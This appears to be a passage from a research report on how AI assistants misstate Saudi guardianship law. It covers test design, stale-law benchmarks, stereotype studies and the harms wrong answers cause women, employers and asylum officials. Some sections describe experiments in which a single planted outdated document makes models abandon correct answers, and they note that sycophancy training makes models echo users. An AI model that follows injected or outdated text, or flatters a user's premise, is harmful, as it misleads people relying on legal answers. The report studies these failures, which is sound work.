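| Work and health | Whether the state requires a guardian's consent to take a job; opening a business; consent to a caesarean; whether a business trip requires a mahram; the father's consent to an abortion for a fetal abnormality |

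The tester should base the answer key on the official Arabic texts and date each answer, because academic papers can be wrong. *Saudi Arabian Parents' Perception of Online Marital Matchmaking Technologies* (2020) states that the 2019 changes let women marry without a male guardian's cooperation. A tester who copied this claim into the answer key would mark correct descriptions of the guardian's role as wrong.

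The correct answer to most of the questions in the table favours the woman's freedom. A model that always answered that women need nobody's permission would get about 13 of the 18 settled questions right (the other two, on police practice and prison, are disputed). The tester can detect such a model by adding a few questions about the past, such as whether a 30-year-old could have renewed her own passport in 2018. A model with accurate information about the reform will give different answers for 2018 and 2026.

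*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used the same kind of question to test models that check whether a cited technical standard is out of date. In the pilot, one model objected to almost every old document, even when the question concerned a date before the document was replaced. That model would have scored very well on a test that included only outdated citations.

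The five wordings should resemble what people actually type:

- a neutral question about the rule;
- a personal question that gives the woman's age and situation;
- an informal version, in Saudi dialect for the Arabic half of the test;
- a question that assumes too much restriction, such as "My father has to approve this on Absher, doesn't he?";
- a question that assumes too much reform, such as "Now that guardianship is over, can I marry without my father?"

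The dialect version is worth including because models may look more accurate in formal Arabic than they would in dialect. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 31 prompts about Saudi dialect and culture, and none scored above 55%. Those prompts were not about law, but a model that misreads a question may answer a different one.

The tester should report results for the two leading wordings separately. They account for 160 of the 400 answers, so including them in the overall figure could make the assistant look worse than it is in normal use if most users ask neutral questions. The leading questions still matter, because people who have read an old article or an exaggerated headline will ask them.

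Each question needs a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence it. The tester should also record the model's version, the date, whether the assistant searched when it had the option, and any pages it found. This record may show that an outdated answer came from an old Human Rights Watch page rather than the model's stored knowledge.

### How precise the result would be

Suppose an assistant gets 40 of the 400 answers wrong, an error rate of 10%. If every answer were independent, the standard error would be

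√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 2.9 points, so the tester could report an error rate of about 7% to 13%. That would be precise enough for most purposes.

But the answers are not independent, because the test includes 20 questions about each fact. An assistant that gives the wrong answer on whether a woman needs her guardian's permission to open a business may repeat the error in both languages and in every wording. In the extreme case, it gets 18 facts right every time and two wrong every time, which also produces 40 errors. The tester has then learned only that it gets 18 of the 20 facts right, and another hundred wordings of the same questions would not show whether it gets any other fact right.

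Statisticians measure this by the correlation between answers on the same fact. It is 0 if one wrong answer doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong, and 1 if the assistant's answers on each fact are either all right or all wrong. With 20 answers per fact, the 400 answers give only as much information as 400 ÷ (1 + 19 × correlation) independent ones.

| Correlation within a fact | Equivalent independent answers | 95% margin around 10% |
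|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±2.9 points |
| 0.1 | 138 | ±5.0 points |
| 0.5 | 38 | ±9.5 points |
| 1 | 20 | ±13 points |

The last margin includes error rates below zero, so the simple formula is not valid here. An exact calculation for two wrong facts out of 20 gives a range of about 1% to 32%.

The real correlation is unknown until someone runs the test. It is unlikely to be 1, because models sometimes change their answer when the wording changes, but it is also unlikely to be close to 0. A tester who reports a margin of 3 points without checking the correlation is therefore probably claiming too much precision.

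A better method is to resample whole facts. Each resample draws 20 facts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates the error rate. The spread of error rates over several thousand resamples gives a fairer margin of error, though still a rough one with only 20 facts. Alrajeh also calculated her margins by resampling, but she doesn't mention keeping the Arabic and English versions of a question together, so her margins may be slightly too narrow. The gap she found between the two laws is much too large for this to explain it.

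Adding facts would narrow the margin of error more than adding wordings. With a correlation of 0.5, 400 answers divided evenly among 80 facts would give a margin of about 5 points, compared with 9.5 for the same number divided among 20 facts. The difficulty is finding 80 separate guardianship facts with settled answers and paying someone to verify them.

The wider margins matter when the tester wants to generalise to other questions about guardianship. If the tester only wants to know how the assistant does on these 20 facts, the choice of facts adds no uncertainty. The design is also more reliable for comparing search on with search off, because the tester asks every question both ways and so easy and hard facts appear equally in both halves. If search corrects 20 answers and makes four correct ones wrong, that is good evidence that it helps on these facts, even if the overall error rate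 is uncertain.

### Counting the three errors separately

The marker should count outdated answers, overstated restrictions and overstated reforms separately, because a single error rate doesn't show which kind of mistake an assistant makes. Two assistants could each be wrong 10% of the time, one because its answers include restrictions that don't exist and the other because its answers say guardianship is over.

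One answer can contain more than one of these errors, so adding the three types together can overstate the error rate. If 36 of the 360 answers on settled facts were wrong, the error rate would be 10%. But if six of those 36 contained two errors each and the rest contained one, there would be 42 errors, perhaps 14 outdated rules, 16 overstated restrictions and 12 overstated reforms. Dividing 42 by 360 would wrongly give an error rate of almost 12%.

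The tester must also choose the right total to divide by. An answer can be outdated only if the rule has changed, which is the case for about seven of the 18 settled facts. The requirement that a guardian make the marriage contract, for example, has not changed. Fourteen outdated answers are 4% of all 360, but 10% of the 140 answers where this error was possible. The second figure is more informative for a user who asks about a reformed rule.

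Refusals need their own category. An assistant that says it does not know and suggests asking the passports directorate has not misstated the law, but it has not helped. If refusals counted as correct, an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing every question. Markers should count invented articles of law separately, so that they can record a correct rule with a false citation.

Two people who know Saudi law should mark every answer without knowing which model wrote it or whether search was on. At five minutes an answer, this would take them about 67 hours in total for each model. They will sometimes disagree. When the three annotators for Alhassoun and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's questions, their initial agreement on which were valid was 86%, and a fourth reviewer settled the cases they could not resolve. If two markers disagreed on 14% of the answers, they would disagree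 on more answers than a model with a 10% error rate would get wrong. The tester should publish the agreement rate with the results.

A language model used to mark chatbot answers may miss outdated rules. In the main experiment by Shah and colleagues, four models checked answers that cited replaced documents. The researchers also gave the models a record of replacements, but deliberately removed some entries so that it listed those replaced documents as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 errors from the documents alone, but only one of 24 with the faulty record. The other three models also did worse with it.

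The published record of Saudi law has a similar gap, since the investment ministry's English edition of the civil procedure law doesn't mark article 169 as modified. A model that relied on the edition's labels to grade answers could pass one based on the old text. It would be safer to give the model a complete answer key and have people check a sample of its grades, including passes.

### Disputed facts

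Two of the 20 facts have no settled answer: what police now do after an absence report, and whether a woman can leave prison without a guardian. The main error rate should exclude them. Removing them leaves 360 answers and widens the simplest margin of error only from 2.9 to 3.1 points.

The marker can still score the 40 disputed answers on a separate scale, with full marks for explaining the conflict in the evidence, half marks for giving one side with a suitable warning, and none for stating one side as certain. The tester should write down the evidence for each side before running the test. Otherwise it would be too easy to decide afterwards that a favourite model had been cautious enough.

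The tester can resolve some disputes by splitting the question. Anyone can check what article 169 says, so that question belongs with the settled facts. How the police have behaved since the 2021 amendment should stay in the disputed group until better evidence appears.

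## Why a model repeats or exaggerates a repealed rule

Even AI models that are now out of date had training cutoffs years after the travel reform of August 2019. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) lists cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and December 2023 for Llama 3.3, so both models' training data could include four years of writing about the reform. An early cutoff can't explain why a current assistant would tell a 30-year-old Saudi woman that her father must renew her passport.

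Missing training data can still explain some errors. Neither of those models could have been trained on the implementing regulations of February 2025, which let a woman ask a court to transfer guardianship before anyone has proposed to her. A stated cutoff is also only a rough guide. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (*Stale-Document Poisoning*, 2026) cite earlier research showing that a model's knowledge sometimes ends before its official cutoff, and they found no exact cutoff for Qwen 2.5, a widely used Chinese model.

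Three explanations are more likely for the travel rule. Old text may outweigh new text in the training data, the assistant may find an outdated page when it searches, or the model may associate Arab women with restrictions whatever the law is. Researchers have tested each idea on other subjects, but apparently not on Saudi guardianship.

### When the law changes after the cutoff

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) shows what happens when a model can't know that a law has changed. Its 312 questions cover six amended German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act. A language model drafted 697 questions from old and new versions of the law, and two senior law students and a lawyer rejected more than half.

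Of the 312 questions, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, by which time the training data of both tested models had ended. In one question, a tenant emails his landlord in February 2025 to object to a notice. Until the end of 2024 he would have needed a signed letter, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. A model whose training data contains only the old rule will give the wrong answer, that his objection is invalid.

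The researchers tested the model in four settings. It answered from stored knowledge, searched the web, or received statute paragraphs that the system had filtered by date and selected in one of two ways. Another language model marked the answers. A legal expert who independently marked a sample of 192 agreed with it closely, especially on whether the outcome was right. The table shows the percentage of the 115 answers that received full marks on each criterion.

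| Model | Setting | Right outcome | Right version of the law | Right reasoning | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Stored knowledge | 40% | 14% | 0% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 17% | 3% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Date filter, table of contents | 83% | 73% | 46% | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Date filter, similarity search | 83% | 75% | 50% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Stored knowledge | 24% | 5% | 0% | 22 |
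| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 56% | 17% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Date filter, table of contents | 83% | 71% | 50% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Date filter, similarity search | 87% | 70% | 51% | 0 |

ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly from stored knowledge, but that score overstates its performance. Many were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers chose questions whose answers differ under the old and new rules, so a score below 50% suggests that the model often applied the old rule.

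Claude refused 22 questions and ChatGPT refused none. The instructions for this setting told the models to rely on the legal texts provided and to say so if they had too little information. No texts were provided, so refusing was reasonable. If the marker counted refusals as wrong, Claude was right on 28 of the 93 questions it answered, or 30%.

The 2019 travel reform is different because it came well before current training cutoffs. The German result is a better guide to what might happen if someone asks an assistant without web search about a passport office procedure that changed last month.

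### How date filtering works

Filtering by date did the most to improve the German answers. The version that used similarity search works like this:

1. The system looks for a date in the question, such as 10 February 2025.
2. It discards every version of a statute's paragraphs that was not in force on that date.
3. The language model identifies the statute that probably applies.
4. A separate model turns the question and the remaining passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar subjects. The system selects the six passages closest to the question.
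5. The language model receives the full paragraphs containing those passages and writes its answer.

In the other version, the language model reads the statute's table of contents and chooses the paragraphs itself. The two versions did about equally well, and Prior and colleagues concluded that finding the law as it stood on the right date matters more than how the system searches for it.

Their main results can't show how much of the improvement came from the dates, because the filtered systems also received the text of the statutes, which a web search may not find. The researchers also removed the date filter for some of the questions and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but they don't give its size.

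*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for 16 Chinese statutes. Each version of an article has a start and end date, and a language model converts any mention of time in the question into a standard date. The researchers added the collection of statutes because web searches often returned shortened provisions mixed with commentary.

A Saudi version would need to use today's date by default, since someone who asks "Can I renew my passport?" usually means now. It could then discard the old article 28 of the travel regulations, which the interior minister deleted in August 2019, so the assistant would never receive the phrase about "applicable instructions" that had let border officials demand a guardian's permission.

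Building the collection would be the hard part, because someone would have to find every version of the relevant statutes, regulations and circulars and record when each stopped applying. The investment ministry's English edition does not mark the 2021 change to article 169, so a system that relied on that edition's labels could leave the old article without an end date. The filter would then keep the repealed text and pass it to the assistant as current law.

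Shah and colleagues tested a partial safeguard for such gaps in their experiment on internet standards. They either warned the checking models that the record of replacements was incomplete or called it an unverified note. Three of the four models then again caught most of the outdated citations they had missed, but they also wrongly flagged more documents that were still in force.

### Why web search is less reliable

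Web search increased the number of right outcomes on the 115 questions by only eight for ChatGPT, compared with 45 for Claude. Each model controlled whether it searched and what it searched for, so part of this difference may come from how they searched.

An assistant can easily leave the date out of a search. Fan and colleagues found that search systems rarely included a date, even when a legal question depended on the date. A search for "Saudi woman passport guardian permission" matches a 2016 report at least as well as a 2019 announcement. Adding "current rules 2026" might help, although a page can contain this year's date and still describe an old rule.

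The German researchers also asked newer models 197 questions about past events to which an older version of the law applied. With web search, the models scored 20 to 24 percentage points higher on events after late October 2014 than on earlier ones. The researchers suspect that search tools favour recent pages. Such a bias would make it harder for a lawyer to find the law as it stood in 2008, but it could help a Saudi woman check whether she can travel under the current rules.

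Web search may work better for the Saudi travel rule than ChatGPT's German results suggest, because the German amendments were technical and newspapers around the world covered the travel reform. The 2025 regulations on guardianship in marriage have received much less coverage, and an assistant that searches for them could find a report that confuses them with the 2022 law.

### Does old text outweigh new text?

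A claim that appears thousands of times in a model's training data should influence it more than one that appears rarely. Decades of reports described Saudi women as needing a guardian's permission to travel, so a model may well repeat that claim sometimes.

*Facts Fade Fast* provides some support for this idea. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 medical questions on which a later evidence review had changed an earlier conclusion. They asked eight models whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated conclusion in 32% to 41% of their answers.

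Those percentages are less striking given that a model choosing at random among the three possible answers would pick the outdated one a third of the time. The old conclusion was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so an outdated answer was often merely too cautious, a much milder mistake than telling a woman she needs a permit that no longer exists.

The researchers also scored each model twice, first against the old conclusions and then against the new ones. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old conclusions, but by less than five points out of 100. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored higher against the new ones.

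OLMo 2's training data are public, so the researchers could search them for the titles of the medical reviews. Older reviews generally appeared more often, which is the imbalance the theory requires. Yet OLMo 2 scored higher overall with the new answers (33.2) than with the old ones (29.3), despite the older reviews being more common.

A larger set of 16,501 medical questions supports the theory better. The models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Their training data ended in 2023, so the cutoff can't explain a decline that started years before. But the questions differ from year to year, and the newer ones may be harder.

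Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on medical advice that had been reversed, and found that models learn about a change once it has been known for long enough. All 12 had perfect or near-perfect scores on reversals from years before their training, but did worse on recent ones. Accuracy on the recent reversals was 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may also have been harder.

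The Saudi travel reform is seven years old and very well known, so it probably resembles the older medical reversals. Current models are more likely to be wrong about the 2025 regulations or the four words deleted from article 169. The test on the Saudi data protection law also suggests that models may get obscure changes wrong. It had only a few answers about a repealed article, but half of them described the article as still in force.

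### How one outdated page can change a correct answer

An assistant can know the current rule and still give the old one after reading an outdated page. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 rules that had been reversed, 100 of them legal. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly without help, then gave the model one outdated document and asked again.

In a medical experiment with about 50 such questions for each model, a Qwen model changed to a wrong answer 37% of the time and a Llama model 30%. When the researchers told the models to follow the document even if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 medical answers it had originally got right after it was given one outdated document.

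The models almost always followed up-to-date documents as well. Their mistake was to trust a document without working out whether it still applied.

A model can repeat a repealed rule even when the document stating it is dated. In a test of 50 reversed rules, researchers kept the document the same and changed only the date for which the model had to answer. The models' answers changed little, even when the new date fell after the rule had ended. But when the prompt stated exactly when the old rule stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new rule in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model switched in 47 or 50, depending on how the researchers presented the information.

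An assistant may repeat the old passport rule from Human Rights Watch's 2016 press release even if it is given the year. Human Rights Watch could reduce this risk by adding a note at the top of the release that the rule ended in August 2019 for women aged 21 and over. The extract that a search tool passes to the assistant would need to include the note.

These experiments probably exaggerate the risk for a well-known reform. The test documents were very short, and the model usually received just one. A real search about Saudi passports would return several pages, and some would describe the 2019 change.

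The researchers also tested groups of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make outdated documents rank higher. Ranking by date would therefore not help much with an undated page such as the Expat Arrivals guide.

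### Evidence that models prefer newer law

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could tell which law governed a Chinese court case, and found the opposite of what the old-text theory predicts. China brought several statutes, including its Contract Law and Property Law, into a new Civil Code in 2021, but judges generally still apply the old statutes to earlier events, even if the lawsuit comes years later.

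The cases came from 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Each model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to list the articles that applied. The score is the number of articles that both the court and the model listed, divided by the number that either one listed. If the court cited three articles and the model named two of them plus a wrong one, the score would be 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

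All nine models scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code governed the case and below 0.25 when an older statute did. After weighting, between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from using the Civil Code where the old law applied. At most 14% came from using the old law where the Civil Code applied.

The models had the necessary knowledge. They were right at least 88% of the time when asked whether a provision came from the Civil Code or an older statute, and more than 80% of the time when asked about the rules for which version applies. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.14 on old-law cases, and giving it more time to reason did not help. A hint about how the law applies over time raised its score to about 0.5.

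If the same preference extends to Saudi law, current models should usually tell a woman that she can travel without a guardian's permission. They would be more likely to answer incorrectly if she asked whether she could have done so in 2018, because they might answer with today's rule.

That comparison calls for caution because the Civil Code gave the new rules a new name and a great deal of publicity, whereas the Saudi reforms changed a few words in existing laws and regulations. The Chinese cases were also recent, which may have made the models more likely to choose the newer law.

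The German evidence that models prefer recent law is mixed. When a past event required an older version of a single provision, models working from stored knowledge often chose the wrong one. ChatGPT-5.2 was right 35% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 15% and DeepSeek v3.2 12%. A strong preference for recent law should also have made the models much more accurate on recent events than on older ones, but that difference was statistically significant only with web search.

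Fan and colleagues asked models to recite articles from 13 versions of Chinese criminal and procedural law dating from 2000 to 2025. The models were most accurate on versions from 2021 and 2022, near their cutoffs, and did worse on older and newer ones. A model may know best the law that was in force shortly before its training ended, which might help explain these results.

A model with a 2025 cutoff would have training data from after the main Saudi reforms, so its stored knowledge should usually give the correct travel rule. An outdated answer is therefore more likely to come from a bad search result or a leading question that assumes the old rule. Ahmed and colleagues cite research showing that training models to please users can make them more likely to agree with what a user says.

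### Stereotypes about Arab women

Some exaggerated restrictions are hard to explain by old laws. Saudi women did not formally need a guardian's permission for a domestic flight even before 2019, so a chatbot's claim that they need it now does not repeat a repealed rule. The model may be applying the old rule on foreign travel to domestic flights, or relying on a general association between Arab women and male control.

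*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) found strong evidence of such an association. GPT-4o drafted debate prompts in English on women's rights, terrorism, religion and economic "backwardness", and two of the researchers edited the drafts until they had 50 on each subject. GPT-4o then used these as examples to produce 1,200 prompts and translated them into six other languages. Each prompt asks a model to write a debate between a "modern-region expert" and a "stereotyped-region expert". In one prompt, the modern-region expert supports women's freedom to choose how they dress, and the stereotyped-region expert defends restrictions on women's dress and movement.

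The model must assign each role to one of five groups: Western, Arabs, South Asians, Indians or Africans. The researchers ran every prompt three times on each of four models and shuffled the list of groups each time, so that its order would not determine the choice. A model with no preference would give each group the stereotyped role about 20% of the time. The table shows how often the models gave that role to Arabs in the women's rights debates.

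| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 99.5% | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94.3% | 94.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 93.5% | 80.1% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 85.5% | 88.0% | 29.4% |

LLaMA-3 had the lowest English figure, 85.5%. In Hindi it usually chose Indians instead, which suggests that the prompt's language affects which group a model associates with restrictions. Switching from English to Arabic made little difference.

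None of these percentages measures legal accuracy, so LLaMA-3's 85.5% doesn't mean that it would be wrong about Saudi women's rights 85.5% of the time. The prompts contain no date and no question about any country's law, and "Arabs" covers people in many countries with different laws. The model must also assign the "stereotyped" role to some group. A model that answered every question about Saudi law correctly could still choose Arabs every time by matching the role to a common stereotype.

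Saeed and colleagues argue that the models did more than recognise stereotypes, because they wrote detailed and offensive arguments for the characters they created. This criticism of the models' writing is fair, but the prompts asked for someone to defend the restrictions. The researchers acknowledge that the label "stereotyped" may have encouraged biased answers and suggest repeating the test with neutral names such as "Expert A" and "Expert B".

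It may be hard to tell whether an error comes from a stereotype or from old text. Until 2019, an accurate article about a Saudi woman's foreign travel had to mention her guardian's permission. A model could learn from thousands of such articles to associate Saudi women with needing permission, then apply that association to situations the old rule never covered.

An experiment could help show whether a country's name affects how a model reads its law. A researcher could write a short travel law that lets anyone aged 21 or over travel without permission, and present it as the law of Saudi Arabia in half the tests and of an invented country in the other half. The researcher would then ask the model to decide, from that text alone, whether a 25-year-old woman needs her father's consent for a domestic flight. If the model wrongly said yes more often for Saudi Arabia, the name would be affecting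 its answers. Asking the same question about a 25-year-old man would show whether the model added the restriction only for women.

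## What follows when a woman, an employer or an official relies on a wrong answer

A woman who acts on a wrong answer bears the consequences, whether the error came from an old web page or a stereotype. No published report seems to describe anyone harmed by a chatbot's answer about Saudi guardianship, but this is only weak evidence that no one has been harmed. A woman who turns down a job because she thinks she needs her father's signature may never learn that she didn't need it, and one whose relatives have forced her home is unlikely to talk to a journalist.

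The harm therefore has to be inferred from Saudi law and from chatbot errors on other subjects. The women, employers and officials in the four situations below are invented.

### What happened after other wrong answers

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to another page on the same website, passengers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the flights, and the airline refused a partial refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus C$161.14 in interest and fees.

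Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

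A Saudi woman who sued the maker of a general-purpose assistant would have a harder case. The maker didn't write the guardianship rules or sell her a ticket, so its duty of care is less obvious. Her loss would also be difficult to value if the answer had led her not to apply for a scholarship.

New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. Reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal advice. The city took it down in early February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), almost two years after the first reports. That article names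 no business that broke the law on the chatbot's advice.

Travellers have had more visible trouble. ChatGPT told Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, that he didn't need a visa for Chile. The OECD incident record *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) says he got stuck at a Chilean airport and missed his conference.

In August 2025 the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass missed a flight to Puerto Rico after asking ChatGPT whether she needed a visa. ChatGPT said no. That was correct, as the travel blog Your Mileage May Vary (2025) pointed out, but she needed an online travel authorisation. Her tearful video from the airport had more than 6.1 million views, according to Ata's *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*. She lost little beyond the flight. View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed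 A Visa* notes that she posted from a concert in Puerto Rico the next day.

Both travellers discovered the mistake because the answer had been too permissive and somebody at an airport stopped them. A woman who wrongly believes she is not allowed to travel does not go to the airport, so nobody corrects her. Collections of AI incidents are therefore likely to miss most errors that overstate restrictions.

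### How people use chatbots for legal questions

Many people with a legal problem have nobody qualified to ask. Ryan and Hardie's *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice* cites a 2023 British survey in which only 52% of people with legal problems got professional help. Another 11% got help from family, friends or other people, and the rest got none.

Ryan and Hardie, who teach law at the Open University, asked four early chatbots, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Google Bard, six questions typical of the university's free law clinic. The chatbots often based their answers on American law without saying so, and some described the fault-based divorce that England and Wales had abolished in April 2022. The test doesn't measure the accuracy of current chatbots because the ones it used are too old. But Ryan and Hardie warned that good writing makes a wrong answer more convincing to someone with no legal knowledge,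 and newer models write better.

In May 2026, the Australian government surveyed 2,000 people aged 18 to 30, and one in three had used AI to plan a trip abroad. Matt Thistlethwaite, an assistant foreign minister, gave the results in DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026). He listed itineraries, destination ideas and budgets as the uses, so the survey doesn't show how many people relied on AI for entry rules.

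Thistlethwaite advised travellers to check everything from AI against the government's travel website. That is sensible, but an official page can also mislead people it was not written for. FCDO's *Living in Saudi Arabia* (2013), which the British foreign ministry rewrote in February 2026, still tells British residents that married women need their husband's permission to leave the country and unmarried women need their father's or guardian's.

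The ministry may be right, since the rules for foreign residents may differ from those for Saudi citizens. But an assistant that retrieved the page could wrongly apply the residents' rule to a Saudi citizen.

### A woman who gives up a job or a scholarship

Suppose a 23-year-old in Dammam gets a job offer from a company in Riyadh and asks an assistant whether her father has to agree, and it wrongly answers that he does. If she expects him to refuse, she may decline the offer without mentioning it to him. The company hires somebody else, and she has no reason to suspect that the answer was wrong. If the job paid 8,000 riyals a month and she needed six months to find another, the mistake would cost her 48,000 riyals.

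If a woman asks her father for permission because of a false answer, he gains bargaining power that the law doesn't give him. Human Rights Watch reported in 2016 that some guardians had demanded large sums in return for letting women work or travel. Her father could now do the same, even if he first heard of the supposed rule from her.

A scholarship abroad is more complicated. The Education Ministry may still require a guardian's consent and a mahram, although Fanack, a website on Middle Eastern affairs, wrote after the 2019 decrees that students could reportedly now go without a mahram.

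If an assistant tells a Saudi woman that she can't study abroad without her father's consent, she may not apply. If it tells her that she needs nobody's consent, she may resign from her job and then find that the ministry requires a form her father won't sign. She should ask the ministry what her programme requires before she turns down a place or gives up anything for it.

### A woman who leaves a violent home

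A 24-year-old whose brother beats her asks a chatbot whether she can move out. It replies that since 2021 Saudi women have been free to live where they choose and that her family can't interfere. She moves into a friend's flat across the city and tells her mother where she is because she thinks the law protects her.

Her father then reports her absent. The police can easily find her and, ALQST warns, may send her back to her family. If she refuses to go home, she could end up in a state care institution. None of this is certain, and nobody has published figures on how often it happens. If she had known about absence reports, she could have kept her address secret and found a lawyer before she left.

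The usual advice to report violence to the police also carries a risk. According to the human rights organisation MENA Rights Group (2024), Maryam al-Otaibi, the writer whose family sued her for living alone, filed a domestic violence complaint against her brothers in 2016. Her father told her to withdraw it, and she refused. The authorities arrested her in April 2017 and later charged her with "parental disobedience" after he filed a complaint against her.

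Leaving the country may be safer than leaving home, and since 2019 a 24-year-old woman has been able to leave on her own passport without an exit permit. But the reform changed only Saudi rules, so it would not have protected Dina Ali Lasloom, also 24, in the Philippines. She was in transit there in April 2017, reportedly on her way to seek asylum in Australia. Human Rights Watch wrote that she was returned to Saudi Arabia against her will.

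An outdated answer is dangerous for this woman too. If she believes she needs her father's permission to fly, she may stay in the house with her brother, or ask her father and reveal that she plans to leave. Exaggerating the restrictions is therefore not a safe default for an assistant.

### An employer who demands a guardian's letter

Suppose a personnel manager in Riyadh asks an assistant whether he needs a guardian's consent to hire a woman. The assistant wrongly says yes, and he adds a consent letter to the firm's standard hiring form. If the firm makes offers to 40 women a year and two of their fathers refuse to sign, those two women lose the jobs they were offered because of an answer they never saw. The same can happen every year until someone corrects the form.

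The manager also exposes the firm to a complaint, since the Labor Law forbids discrimination in hiring. Saying that a chatbot told him to ask for the letter would be a poor defence, because he chose to demand it and could have read the law. *Moffatt* supports this view only loosely, because it concerned a company's own chatbot and because a Canadian small-claims decision has no authority in Saudi Arabia.

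Guidance from home may not help a foreign employer. The British government has withdrawn its 2017 guide for companies, *Overseas business risk for Saudi Arabia*, and marked the page as outdated. The Saudi labour ministry's edition of the law is a better place to check.

An answer that overstates the reforms would do much less damage here. If the manager believes that guardianship has ended completely, he is wrong about marriage, but he will hire the woman without asking for a letter, as the law requires.

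### An asylum official who takes either error as fact

A woman who claims asylum generally has to show that she risks persecution, that her own state won't protect her and that she couldn't live safely in another part of the country. An official who misunderstands Saudi law could misjudge any of these points.

If an official believes that the 2021 amendment lets every adult woman choose her home, he may decide that a claimant from Jeddah could simply move to Dammam. Some Saudi women feared this kind of reasoning as soon as the 2019 reforms came out. In SBS's *'Nothing changes'*, a Saudi refugee in Australia said the government had made the changes partly to "make it harder for women to get their refugee applications accepted". She gave no evidence of that motive, but an official who overestimates the reforms could still refuse a claim, whatever the government intended.

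An outdated answer could also defeat a genuine claim. Suppose the claimant says that at 25 she renewed her passport herself and flew out alone. An official who believes that Saudi women still need a guardian's permission to do this may conclude that she is lying, and then doubt what she says about her father's violence. In another case, the same mistake could lead him to accept a weak claim based only on an exit permit requirement that no longer exists.

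A Canadian decision shows how an official can avoid depending on the travel rule. In the Refugee Protection Division's *2019 RLLR 112*, a Saudi woman won protection in November 2019 using a package of country documents from March, five months before the reform. The package's age mattered little because the decision rested on her credible account of abuse by her mother, brothers and former husband, a medical report about her burn scars, and the failure of the police to help. The adjudicator also found that her former husband could probably trace her anywhere in Saudi Arabia.

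A general statement about a country can't replace evidence about a particular person. In *2020 FC 625*, a judge of Canada's Federal Court set aside a decision against a stateless Palestinian family who had lived in Saudi Arabia. The mother said that the religious police had detained and beaten her over her clothes and make-up. The decision-maker had responded that everyone in Saudi Arabia had to follow "prevailing cultural norms". The judge called this blanket statement dangerous and sent the case to a different decision-maker. No chatbot was involved, but an official who copied a general statement about Saudi women from a chatbot could make the same mistake.

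British officials already use two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises interviews with claimants, and the other searches and summarises the government's notes on their countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in the 2024 pilots, specialists checked every interview summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

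The country search tool is more relevant to guardianship. It saved officials an average of 37 minutes per case, and users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. A sample of decisions showed no effect on quality. But the evaluation doesn't report how many answers were wrong, and a user who doesn't know Saudi law could be satisfied with a wrong one.

The Home Office has said that officials can't decide a case with the search tool alone and need to open the full country note. In a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Home Office, 2026), the minister Alex Norris called the interview tool "an aid to case working". Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials have no duty to check the output against the original and that a summary influences them before they decide. Their objection is strong, because an official can open a long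 note and still rely on the summary. However, they report no case in which either tool misdescribed Saudi guardianship.

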